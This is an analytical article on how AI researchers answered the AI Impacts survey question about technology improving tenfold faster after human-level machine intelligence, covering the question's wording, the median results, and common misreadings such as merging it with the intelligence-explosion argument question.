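# The AI Impacts survey question on tenfold faster technological progress after human-level AI

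## The survey and the wording of the question

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts, is a recurring survey of AI researchers about the future of their field. One question asks how likely it is that the worldwide rate of technological improvement will rise dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years and within thirty years of machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports median answers of 20% for two years and 80% for thirty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

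The meaning of those two numbers depends on who answered the survey and on how they interpreted about fifty words of questionnaire text that leave much unspecified.

### Who answered

AI Impacts, based in Berkeley, California, says on its website that it answers "decision-relevant questions about the future of artificial intelligence". Two of its researchers, Katja Grace and John Salvatier, ran the first ESPAI in May and June 2016 with three academics from Oxford and Yale. The survey population was everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*).

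For the second round, in the summer of 2022, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the authors from the same two conferences, because another survey team needed the other half. The third round, in October 2023, was far larger. AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to every author whose address it could find. It also offered everyone $50, after a pilot showed a substantially higher response rate among people who expected payment.

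| Round | Where the invited researchers had published | Contacted | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS, ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 18,459 (working addresses) | 2,778 | 15% |

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the research on the 2022 and 2023 rounds. A fourth round has followed. In July 2025 Grace replied to AlexChalk (2025), in the forum thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon".

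Only some of the respondents counted in the table answered the question about faster technological progress (the speed-up question). The full 2022 questionnaire fills 42 printed pages, but AI Impacts told respondents to expect about fifteen minutes, so the survey software gave each person a random selection of the questions. In 2023 the speed-up question was one of a set of three, and each respondent got only one of them. The other two were about the arrival of superintelligent machines and the soundness of an argument for an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) records 298 answers to the speed-up question, about one for every nine people who took part.

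Random assignment does not bias the result, since the 298 should resemble the other respondents apart from chance, but it does make the result noisier than a headline figure of 2,778 researchers would suggest. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) made an exception to fresh random assignment. It gave people who had taken part in an earlier survey the questions they had seen before, so that their answers could be compared over time.

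### High-level machine intelligence

The speed-up question starts from the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore aspects of a task where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

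This definition of HLMI is very demanding. "Every task" includes manual work, so a system that outperformed every scientist and programmer but could not install a kitchen would not qualify. The cost condition also excludes a machine that does better research than any human but costs ten times a human's salary.

The 2016 team reviewed all the previous surveys of AI experts and adapted its definition of HLMI from a less demanding one, which Müller and Bostrom had used in a survey in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports on that survey, which defined HLMI as a machine that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was, and Müller and Bostrom conceded that they might have done better to specify what they meant by "most". The 2016 team replaced "most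 human professions" with every task, required better performance than human workers and added the condition on cost. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) attributes these changes partly to a fear that people had taken the earlier term to mean a fairly low level of performance.

Müller and Bostrom's survey is also the forerunner of the speed-up question, though it did not include that question. They sent their questionnaire to four groups: participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Of 549 people, 170 replied. Müller and Bostrom asked them to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and then to estimate the chance that machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human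 in most professions" would exist within two years of that point, and within thirty years. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. For the thirty-year period, the median was 90% among the people from the general-intelligence conferences and 50% among the most-cited authors.

The ESPAI question has the same two periods as Müller and Bostrom's and almost the same opening words, so the 2016 team presumably took both from them. But Müller and Bostrom asked about superintelligence, meaning how good the machines become, which the ESPAI covers in a separate question. The speed-up question is about how fast technology improves across the world as a result. Someone could expect superintelligence without the speed-up, for instance because they think experiments, construction and safety testing would hold back even a brilliant machine. Müller and Bostrom's 75% and the ESPAI's 80%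 therefore measure different things, even though the figures are close.

### The question, phrase by phrase

The question has the same wording in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the 2022 questionnaire and the 2023 results page. A few people in an initial round in 2016 may have seen a slightly different version, but AI Impacts left any such answers out of its results. Changes in wording therefore can't explain differences between the three surveys' results, though the wording itself is ambiguous.

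The first sentence of the question is an instruction to "assume that HLMI will exist at some point", so every answer is a probability conditional on HLMI existing. The answers don't show when respondents expect HLMI, or whether they expect it at all. Someone who expects it in five years and someone who expects it in two centuries can give the same pair of answers, such as 20% and 80%.

Turning an answer to this question into a dated forecast also requires a probability that HLMI will exist by a given date. A researcher might give HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2047, which matches the combined forecast from the 2023 round, and give a 20% chance to a speed-up within two years of HLMI. If that 20% holds whatever the arrival date, the chance that HLMI arrives by 2047 and a speed-up follows within two years is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. If another researcher gives HLMI only a 5% chance of existing by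 2047, the same 20% yields 1%.

When AI Impacts asks directly for the date of HLMI, it tells people to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". It did not repeat that condition in the speed-up question, which is a smaller gap in the wording. Some respondents could reasonably lower their thirty-year answer because they worry about a war or about governments halting the technology, while others could assume no such disruption.

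The two-year period in the question ("within two years of that point") begins when HLMI exists. Because HLMI is defined by feasibility, the period begins when machines *could* do every task better and more cheaply, whether or not anyone has put them to work. Companies might still have to build the robots and data centres, and regulators might still have to approve them. On this reading two years is a short time, and a low answer may express doubt about the speed of deployment rather than about what the machines can do.

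The strict definition of HLMI has the opposite effect, however. Both windows begin only when machines can do every task, and by then machines may have been doing most research for years and much of the deployment may be over. Respondents have to decide which of these situations to imagine. The thirty-year window reduces this problem but does not remove it. It also includes the first two years, so a consistent respondent cannot give it a lower probability than the two-year window.

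The increase must come about "as a result of machine intelligence", which rules out a boom with another cause, such as a large rise in the number of human scientists. The wording does not require HLMI itself to be the cause. Less capable AI systems are also machine intelligence, so an acceleration they began before HLMI might count if the increase falls inside the window.

The question is about an increase in "the rate of global technological improvement". "Rate" means speed, so a world with much better technology than today's, still improving at today's pace, would not qualify. "Global" presumably excludes a burst confined to one industry or country, and a tenfold acceleration in AI software alone would not obviously be enough. AI Impacts names no measure of the rate, so respondents have to interpret it themselves. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, before some questions about the causes of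 AI progress, AI Impacts acknowledges that "progress in AI capabilities" is an imprecise concept and asks for "progress as you naturally conceive of it". The speed-up question has no such note, although its subject is broader and vaguer.

An illustration helps to show how large a tenfold change would be. Suppose that productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and other inputs, stood in for the level of technology, and suppose that it grew by 1% a year. (Both are assumptions for the sake of the example. Neither comes from the survey.) The time it takes to double is then

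ln 2 / ln 1.01 ≈ 70 years.

At ten times the rate, 10% a year, it is

ln 2 / ln 1.10 ≈ 7 years.

Over thirty years, growth of 1% a year makes the economy about 35% more productive, while growth of 10% a year makes it more than seventeen times as productive. Two years at the faster rate brings about as much improvement as nineteen years at the slower one.

Productivity is only one possible measure of technological progress, and the choice of measure affects the answer. Productivity rises when firms use better methods, so it would probably lag behind the inventions. A respondent who thinks of discoveries, patents or the performance of the best laboratory equipment could expect a jump within two years of HLMI, while another who expects the same future but thinks of productivity might not expect one that soon.

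The rate must "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)", so ten is an example of a dramatic increase, not the threshold for one. Many respondents probably took it as the threshold anyway, because it is the only number given. But a respondent could also count a threefold increase as dramatic. In the productivity example, that would mean growth of 3% a year and a doubling time of about 23 years, which is a remarkable change but much smaller than the tenfold case. Anyone who read the question this way gave a probability at least as high as their probability for a tenfold increase, and very likely higher. So "researchers put a 20% chance on tenfold faster progress" is a little stronger than what AI Impacts asked. The question also doesn't specify how long the faster rate must last, so a single extraordinary year might or might not count.

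The last gap is that the question doesn't state the baseline for the tenfold increase. Respondents could compare with the rate of progress at the time of the survey, the rate just before HLMI, or some long-run average. The choice hardly matters if technology improves at a steady pace until HLMI arrives, but it matters a great deal if AI has already sped up progress by then. Respondents had reason to find that plausible. When asked about their own areas of AI, most said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first (67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023, according to Grace and colleagues). Those answers concern AI research, not technology at large, but they come from people who were used to the pace of progress changing.

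If AI has already raised productivity growth from 1% to 3% a year by the eve of HLMI, the size of a tenfold increase depends on which rate is the baseline. Ten times the old rate is 10% a year, only a little more than triple the 3% rate. Ten times the 3% rate is 30% a year, which would double productivity in under three years.

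## What researchers answered in 2016, 2022 and 2023

The median answers were the same in all three surveys, even though respondents could interpret the question in many ways. Grace and colleagues call the answers "remarkably stable". The forecast for HLMI itself, shown in the last column of the table, did change.

| Survey | Median chance of a speed-up within two years of HLMI | Median chance within thirty years | People who answered | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance |
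|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 20% | 80% | 225 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 20% | 80% | 339 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 20% | 80% | 298 (two years), 297 (thirty years) | 2047 |

(AI Impacts first published the 2022 date as 2059. Small changes to the code and the data cleaning later moved it by a year.)

Nearly two thirds of participants answered the speed-up question in 2016, a little under half in 2022 and about 11% in 2023. The 2023 medians therefore come from fewer people than the 2022 medians, even though almost four times as many researchers took part. Fewer people answered because the survey assigned questions at random, not because participants skipped this one. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Katja Grace wrote in October 2025, an average of 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question in 2023 answered it.

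### What a median of 20% means

The 2016 answers varied widely around the median. For the two-year window, Grace and colleagues give an interquartile range of 5% to 50%, so about a quarter of the respondents, some 56 people, put the chance at 5% or less, and about as many put it at 50% or more.

The quartiles also put limits on two numbers that the 2016 paper does not report. At most a quarter of respondents answered above 50%, meaning they thought a speed-up within two years was more likely than not. The mean must lie between 19% and 44%. The lower limit is the average if everyone in each quarter of the ranking gave the lowest answer possible for that quarter (0%, 5%, 20% and 50%), and the upper limit is the average if they gave the highest (5%, 20%, 50% and 100%).

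AI Impacts' results pages for 2022 and 2023 give the medians for the speed-up question but not the quartiles. Readers can calculate the spread from the anonymised answers to both rounds, which AI Impacts has put online. In December 2024, Ben Weinstein-Raun, who helped to run the survey, published a reanalysis of the 2023 round on the AI Impacts blog, with open-source code.

Five invented respondents show how easy it is to misread the medians:

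| Respondent | Within two years | Within thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 60% |
| D | 60% | 80% |
| E | 80% | 95% |

The medians are 20% and 80%, as in the real survey. Two of the five (D and E), or 40%, think a speed-up within two years is more likely than not, and the group's mean estimate is 35%. So the 20% median is neither the share of the group that expects that speed-up nor the group's average estimate.

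Nobody in the group gave the pair of answers 20% and 80%, either. C gave the median answer for two years and D gave it for thirty. The differences between each person's two answers are 85, 20, 40, 20 and 15 points, with a median of 20, so the 60-point gap between the medians does not show that researchers see a 60% chance of the speed-up starting between the second year and the thirtieth.

The gap between median and mean can be large in the real survey too. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority of high answers raised the mean without changing the median. The 2016 answers to the speed-up question were also lopsided. The upper quartile was 30 points above the median and the lower quartile was 15 points below it, so the mean was probably higher than the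 median of 20%.

The thirty-year median was 80%, meaning at least half of the respondents put the chance at 80% or higher. Most of them therefore expected a dramatic speed-up within thirty years of HLMI, if HLMI comes. The share who expected this could be larger or smaller than 80%, depending on how many people answered between 50% and 80%.

### The date of HLMI moved and the speed-up medians did not

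Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years closer, after changing by only one year in the previous six. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, so it isn't surprising that researchers revised their dates. The wider range of venues in 2023 can't explain the change, because Grace and colleagues found that HLMI forecasts from the old and new venues differed by only about a quarter of a year.

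Researchers could consistently expect HLMI sooner and keep the same view of what follows, because they answered the speed-up question on the assumption that HLMI already exists. An earlier date could still have led them to lower or raise their estimates of the speed-up. It leaves less time to build the robots and laboratories that a technological boom would need, but researchers who have just watched AI improve faster than expected might expect more such surprises after HLMI.

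I would be wrong to read the identical medians as proof that nobody changed their mind, and the five invented respondents show why.

If D and E cut their two-year answers to 25% and 30%, the mean falls from 35% to 18% and nobody still thinks a quick speed-up is more likely than not, but the median stays at 20%. Something like this happened on the survey's question about the intelligence explosion argument. AI Impacts recorded a rise in "likely" answers from 17% in 2016 to 26% in 2022, but the median band didn't change. Round numbers probably also help keep the median still. Respondents typed a percentage into a blank, and if many typed exactly 20%, the median could stay there while a fair number of other answers changed.

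The HLMI date is a more sensitive measure. Grace and colleagues fit a probability curve to each person's answers and average the curves, so every answer affects the result. They also tested the change between 2022 and 2023 among people who gave the number of years until HLMI reached a 50% chance. With the most extreme answers excluded, the average fell by about twelve years, far more than chance would explain. They report no such test for the speed-up question. Its median answer did not change, but the published medians don't show whether the rest of the distribution did.

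### Why the medians don't multiply into a date

A reader can multiply together one researcher's estimates of the chance of HLMI by 2047 and the chance of a speed-up within two years. Multiplying the survey's medians in the same way can give a badly wrong result for the group.

Suppose the five invented respondents also gave their chances of HLMI by 2047, and that the answers were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The median is 50%, so the product of the medians is 10%. What the group believes on average depends on who gave which answer:

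- If A gave 10%, B 30% and so on up to E with 90%, the people who expect HLMI soon also expect a quick speed-up. Their five products average about 26%.
- If the order is reversed, so that A gave 90% and E gave 10%, the products average just under 10%.

The medians are the same in both cases. Telling which case is closer to the truth would require looking at people who answered both questions. In 2023 there should be about 180 of them, since about 62% of participants got the HLMI question and AI Impacts assigned the two questions independently.

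Even for a single person, the product isn't the chance of a speed-up by a given year. That requires adding up all the years in which HLMI might arrive:

P(speed-up by year T) = Σ P(HLMI arrives in year t) × P(speed-up within T − t years, given HLMI in year t),

where the sum runs over every year t up to T. Take someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and a speed-up an 80% chance within thirty years of it. Multiplying gives 40%, which looks like a forecast for 2077. But it leaves out every case in which HLMI arrives after 2047 and the speed-up still comes before 2077, so the person's real probability for 2077 is probably higher. To calculate it, one would need their chance of a speed-up after five years, ten years and every other gap, and AI Impacts asked about only two.

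### Two years or thirty

The two medians give very different impressions, and AI Impacts and its collaborators have at different times presented each one alone.

The main text of the 2016 paper gives only the two-year figure for this question, a median of 20%. It appears under the statement that explosive progress after HLMI "is seen as possible but improbable", next to a 10% median for vastly superhuman AI within two years. The thirty-year median, 80%, is in a table in the supplementary material. AI Impacts wrote in the summary at the top of its 2022 results page that the rate of technological improvement would "probably (80%)" increase dramatically within thirty years of HLMI, and gave the 20% further down the page. The medians had not changed, but someone who compared only the 2016 main text with the 2022 summary could easily think that researchers had gone from doubting a speed-up to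 expecting one.

The papers on the 2023 survey give both figures. Taking the speed-up question and its two companion questions together, Grace and colleagues still conclude that the median participant "did not overall expect" an intelligence explosion, though they add that participants gave the possibility substantial credence. This conclusion fits the two-year answers, but on the thirty-year answers alone, the median participant did expect technological progress to speed up dramatically. The conclusion therefore depends on how soon a speed-up must come to count as an explosion.

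It also helps to look at the two figures as one person's view, with the caution that perhaps few people gave exactly this pair. Someone who answers 20% and 80% puts 20 percentage points on the first two years and 60 on the following twenty-eight. That is 10 points a year at first and about 2 points a year afterwards. Part of the drop is automatic, because a speed-up that has already happened can't happen again. Allowing for this, the chance in any one year, if the speed-up has not yet come, is

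1 − 0.80^(1/2) ≈ 11% in each of the first two years, and

1 − (0.20/0.80)^(1/28) ≈ 5% in each year after that.

So a person with these views thinks the speed-up is about twice as likely per year just after HLMI as in the decades that follow. The two-year figure is low mostly because two years is a short time. If the later chance were a steady 5% a year, this person's overall probability would reach 50% between eleven and twelve years after HLMI. Neither of the survey's horizons is close to that point, which is partly why the 20% answer seems so sceptical and the 80% answer so confident.

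### The 2024 survey

In the October 2025 FAQ, Grace wrote that the results of the 2024 survey were "coming soon". By November 2026 the group's homepage had announced them in a report from AI Impacts. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the answers of 1,580 people who had published at leading AI venues. The homepage announcement gives no figures for the speed-up question, so it doesn't show whether the median stayed the same in a fourth survey. The report's subtitle includes the words "sooner than we thought", which suggests that the expected arrival of advanced AI moved closer again. If AI Impacts gave the speed-up question to the same share of participants as in 2023, about 170 people answered it.

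## Why it is not the intelligence explosion question

AI Impacts (2022) grouped the speed-up question with the argument question and the superintelligence question under the heading "Intelligence explosion" in its questionnaire. The three questions are about different things, though the shared heading makes it easy to treat them as versions of one question.

| | Speed-up question | Argument question | Superintelligence question |
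|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | HLMI exists | AI systems do nearly all research and development | HLMI exists |
| Outcome | Technology worldwide improves dramatically faster, e.g. ten times | A feedback loop "could" make technological progress more than ten times faster | Machines are vastly better than humans at all professions |
| Time window | Within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI | A short period of less than 5 years, with no stated start | Within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI |
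| Answer format | Two percentages, typed in | One of five bands, from "quite unlikely" to "quite likely" | Two percentages, typed in |
| Median answer | 20% and 80% in all three surveys | "About even chance (41–60%)" in all three surveys | 10% and 50% in 2016, 10% and 60% in 2022 and 2023 |

The two triggers in the table could occur years apart, in either order. AI systems might be doing nearly all research before HLMI arrives, if people can still wire houses more cheaply than robots can. HLMI could also come first, because the argument question's condition depends on what AI systems actually do rather than what they could do. If companies and universities kept their human researchers for a decade after HLMI, that condition would not be met until later.

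The speed-up in the question also doesn't require a feedback loop. It would happen if machines multiplied the world's research effort fiftyfold and technology improved ten times faster as a result, even if later improvements in AI added nothing more.

### Which question deserves the name

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s for a process in which machines design better machines, which far surpass human intelligence. The meaning has stayed close to that. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and defined the term for them as AI building ever better AI, with exponential growth in AI capabilities and, past a certain point, no need for human intervention. On that definition, an intelligence explosion could happen inside a few data centres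 while medicine, energy and transport improved at their usual pace. The answer to the speed-up question would then be "no", at least for a while.

The superintelligence question is closer to Good's outcome, though it doesn't mention a loop either. In the main text of their 2016 survey paper, Grace and colleagues used the term "intelligence explosion" for this question, explaining it as the idea that AI will quickly become vastly superior to humans once HLMI exists. They gave the result for two years after HLMI, a median of 10% with an interquartile range of 1% to 25%. Someone who read only the later papers could instead take the intelligence explosion figure to be 20%, 80% or "about even".

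In the superintelligence question, AI Impacts explains "vastly better" in brackets as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". A machine that does every job about as well as the best human, at a thousandth of the price, would therefore count. Most people would set a higher bar for superintelligence, yet the median probabilities for machines that meet this definition are still lower than those for the speed-up. So respondents seem to have thought that technological progress could speed up dramatically without machines that are vastly better than people. In 2023, however, separate groups of respondents answered the two questions.

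### How researchers rated the argument

The argument in the intelligence explosion question has two steps. The first is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. The second is that within five years this feedback loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order ...". AI Impacts then asks, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

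| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 21% or 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% or 25% | 20% | 23% |
| People who answered | 232 | 386 | 299 |

The 2016 column has two versions because the sources differ by one percentage point. Grace and colleagues' 2016 paper gives 21% for "about even" and 26% for "quite unlikely", while AI Impacts' 2022 results page gives 22% and 25%. That is only two or three people out of 232, but it matters because exactly half of the respondents chose "about even" or higher on the paper's figures, which puts the median on the border between "unlikely" and "about even".

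A respondent could accept the first step and reject the second. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses existing terms for the two possible outcomes. In a "foom", an improvement in AI software leads to a more than proportional improvement in the research that AI then produces, and progress accelerates. In a "fizzle", the resulting improvement in research is less than proportional, and progress slows.

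A toy calculation shows how much can depend on the size of those returns. Suppose that a first improvement in AI makes research 50% faster, and that each improvement leads to another that is 80% as large on a logarithmic scale. The total speed-up approaches

1.5^(1/(1 − 0.8)) = 1.5^5 ≈ 7.6 times,

which falls short of tenfold. If each improvement is 90% as large as the last, the total approaches 1.5^10, or about 58 times. (How long this takes is a further question.) Two researchers who agree that the loop exists, and even that it eventually runs down, could still disagree about the argument's conclusion because one of them expects slightly better returns. The five answer bands can't show which step a respondent doubted.

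Respondents also have to decide what "broadly correct" means. Someone who thinks the loop would make progress five times faster over ten years might call the argument broadly correct because the mechanism works, or incorrect because its figures for the speedup and the time period are both wrong.

### Where the forecast reading came from

The confusion can be traced to the survey team's own work. Grace and colleagues' January 2024 preprint on the 2023 survey includes a chart of answers to the argument question. According to its caption, a majority since 2016 have thought there is at least about an even chance that "technological progress becomes more than an order of magnitude faster" within five years of HLMI. Grace and colleagues kept the caption when the paper appeared in a journal in October 2025, but moved the chart to the appendix.

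The caption changes the question by presenting respondents' ratings of an argument as a forecast. The argument was about what a feedback loop "could" do, but in the caption progress "becomes" faster. The caption also replaces AI systems that do nearly all research and development with HLMI, and turns the five years over which the loop acts into a deadline that starts at HLMI. The result is very close to the speed-up question with a five-year window, a version AI Impacts has never asked.

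The caption has some justification, because the questionnaire block opens with the definition of HLMI, so people who got the argument question may well have had HLMI in mind. Grace and colleagues also introduce the question in the main text as one about what might happen after HLMI. But the argument itself doesn't mention HLMI, and respondents didn't have to assume it.

The results also don't clearly support the word "majority". The share who chose "about even" or higher was 50% or 51% in 2016, 54% in 2022 and 53% in 2023. With samples of this size, the 95% margin of error is between 5 and 6.5 percentage points, so in each year the true share among the researchers the survey is meant to represent could be half or less.

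The journal version of the chart adds a new mistake by reversing the percentages in its labels, which run from "Quite likely (0-20%)" to "Quite unlikely (81-100%)". The questionnaire, the 2016 paper and the results pages all pair "quite likely" with 81–100%, and the chart's caption only makes sense if the words are right and the numbers are wrong. A reader who trusted the numbers would conclude that 47% of the 2023 respondents put the chance above 60%, when 47% put it at 40% or below.

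Other labels in these papers also blur the three questions. The preprint's results table labels the speed-up question "explosive progress", although the question contains no form of the word "explosion". One sentence in the preprint also gives the superintelligence question's time frames as 2 and 20 years, while its table correctly lists 2 and 30. The journal version corrects this error.

### Testing the merged reading

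If the argument question were a forecast, it would be hard to say what the forecast was. In 2023, 53% of respondents rated the argument "about even" or better, and 71% rated it "about even" or worse, with the 24% in the middle band counted in both figures. The first figure could be read as cautious support and the second as cautious doubt.

Another test is to ask what the speed-up answers imply for five years after HLMI. Nobody gave a five-year figure, but the medians for two and thirty years allow a rough estimate. On a straight line between them, the five-year value is

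20% + (3/28) × 60% ≈ 26%.

With the steady chance of about 5% a year that the two medians imply after the second year, the result is

1 − 0.80 × (0.20/0.80)^(3/28) ≈ 31%.

Both estimates are at least ten points below the 41–60% band that contains the median answer to the argument question. The numbers would probably be closer if the two questions measured the same thing.

This arithmetic is only illustrative, because it treats two group medians as one person's beliefs and the result depends on the curve drawn between them. If the higher rate of the first two years, about 11% a year, continued through the fifth, the five-year figure would be 1 − 0.80^(5/2), or about 43%, which is just inside the band. The arithmetic therefore doesn't rule out merging the questions. The better reason to keep them separate is that one person can sensibly give very different answers to each.

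Take someone who thinks the argument has a 50% chance of being broadly correct. If it is correct, they give a 50% chance that the speed-up actually happens within five years of HLMI, because regulation or a shortage of chips might hold it back. If it is wrong, they allow a 2% chance that technology speeds up that much anyway. Their overall probability for five years is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 26%.

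This person would tick "about even chance" on the argument question and would also fit the straight-line estimate.

The answers can also differ much more. A researcher might rate the argument at 90% but give the speed-up only 10% within two years of HLMI, because they expect the loop to speed up progress earlier, before robots can do the last manual tasks. Progress would then already be very fast when HLMI arrives, and a further tenfold increase would be unlikely. Another researcher might put the argument at 15% and the thirty-year speed-up at 80%, because they doubt that the loop could work in under five years but expect a huge machine workforce to transform technology over three decades.

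Readers could check how often real respondents combined the answers in these ways, because AI Impacts has published the anonymised data from its 2022 survey. The three questions received 339, 386 and 371 answers, or 1,096 in all, from a survey with 738 participants, so at least 179 people must have answered more than one. The 2023 data can't be used for this, because no respondent got more than one of the questions.

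### How others have restated the results

The caption's version has spread beyond the survey team. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, uses the surveys as evidence that AI might speed up its own development. It uses the caption's wording, describing the surveys as asking about progress more than ten times faster within five years of HLMI. But the 20% median it then gives comes from a different question, the speed-up question, and applies to two years. The paper also omits the thirty-year median of 80%. These errors do little damage to its argument, because it concludes only that the surveys are "consistent with the possibility of rapidly accelerating growth", which the actual answers to either question support.

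Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) makes a different mistake in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The article reports that 53% of respondents to the 2023 survey "thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely". The 53% includes everyone who chose "about even chance", a band that starts at 41%. Only 29% chose a band wholly above 50%. If the answers in the middle band were spread evenly across it, about 42% of respondents would have put the chance at 50% or higher.

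Hastings-Woodhouse also reports the rating of an argument as a forecast. The argument in the survey assumes that AI does nearly all research and development, but the article treats this as part of the event whose likelihood respondents supposedly estimated, and changes "nearly all" to "the majority". Someone who thought that AI would never take over research could still have rated the argument highly. The article also introduces the figure with the size of the whole survey, although only 299 people answered this question. It correctly takes the feedback loop and the five years from the question itself, and doesn't bring in HLMI.

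Other writers have kept the questions apart. The blog Slate Star Codex reproduced the 2016 answers under the label "Chance intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct", with the percentage range beside each band, so readers could see that respondents were judging an argument. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports all three results separately, but gives only the thirty-year medians for the speed-up and superintelligence questions. The 2022 results page from AI Impacts has the most careful summary of the argument question. It reports that 54% chose "about even" or higher and explains that this corresponds to a probability above 40%, a detail missing from the Future of Life Institute article.

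## How much weight the answers can bear

The obvious worry about the answers is the low response rate. About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts wrote to in 2023 didn't take part.

### The people who didn't reply

Katja Grace responds to this objection in AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, which found that the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, who recruited in a similar way, got 4%. So the AI Impacts survey's 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of this kind.

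An ordinary response rate can still hide a bias. For an average, the error is

(1 − response rate) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average).

If the people who replied in 2023 gave answers ten points higher on average than the non-respondents would have given, the survey's average is 8.5 points too high. Nobody knows what the non-respondents would have answered, so Grace has to argue that the two groups are probably alike.

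The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people could not easily decide whether to take part based on their views about risk. Payment and repeated reminders gave people with no special interest in the subject a reason to reply. Of those who started, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% answered an ordinary question.

Given the last two figures, people quitting or skipping questions could not have biased the 2023 results much. The risk was greater in 2022, when only 73% finished the survey, as Grace and colleagues report. If the 27% who dropped out would all have given lower answers to the speed-up question than everyone who stayed, the true median for that year would be at about the 32nd percentile of the recorded answers. But the median was 20% again in 2023, when hardly anyone dropped out, so the 2022 dropouts probably made little difference.

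AI Impacts also looked up demographic details of many non-respondents. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate. They made up only about a tenth of the researchers contacted, so even if their average two-year answer were 20 points below men's, their lower response rate would raise the survey's average by less than one point. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and tended to expect HLMI earlier. The FAQ doesn't report either group's views on the speed-up.

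Grace's most direct checks on opinion concern extinction risk. Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, she found a median probability of 5% for human extinction or something similarly severe, the same as among all respondents. She also calculated that the median would still be 5% if the least worried people had dropped out or skipped the question. The FAQ reports neither check for the speed-up question, but Grace and colleagues say in their paper that they looked for response bias on "some questions" and found none that would change the results much.

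The vague invitation protects less against selection bias on this question than on extinction risk. It mentions AI progress, though not risk, and researchers who expect AI to change little might not want to spend fifteen minutes on a survey about that.

Even so, enthusiasts probably can't explain the 20% median. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If all of them had answered the speed-up question and had given higher answers than everyone else, removing them would move the median to about the 45th percentile of the original answers. In 2016 the 25th percentile was 5% and the 50th was 20%, so the new median would be between those values, probably nearer to 20%.

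### The effect of wording

There is stronger evidence that a question's wording can change the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents when HLMI, which covers every task, would arrive, and asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116.

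An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the forecasts put machines doing every occupation 69 years after machines doing every task. In the 2022 forecasts, the gap was 104 years.

Differences in the instructions and earlier questions may explain some of the gap. AI Impacts told only the first group to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering, the second group had to consider four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may well have led them to give later dates. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

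The speed-up question assumes that HLMI exists, so the answers depend partly on what researchers take HLMI to mean. Some may imagine a world where surgeons and builders are still decades from being replaced, which would give them reason to doubt that technology will improve ten times faster within two years. Others who take the definition literally are answering about much more capable machines.

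Two versions of the HLMI question provide a cleaner test of wording. AI Impacts gave half of the respondents a list of future dates and asked for the probability of HLMI by each one. It gave the other half a list of probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away and the second group put it 17 years away, although both were forecasting the same event.

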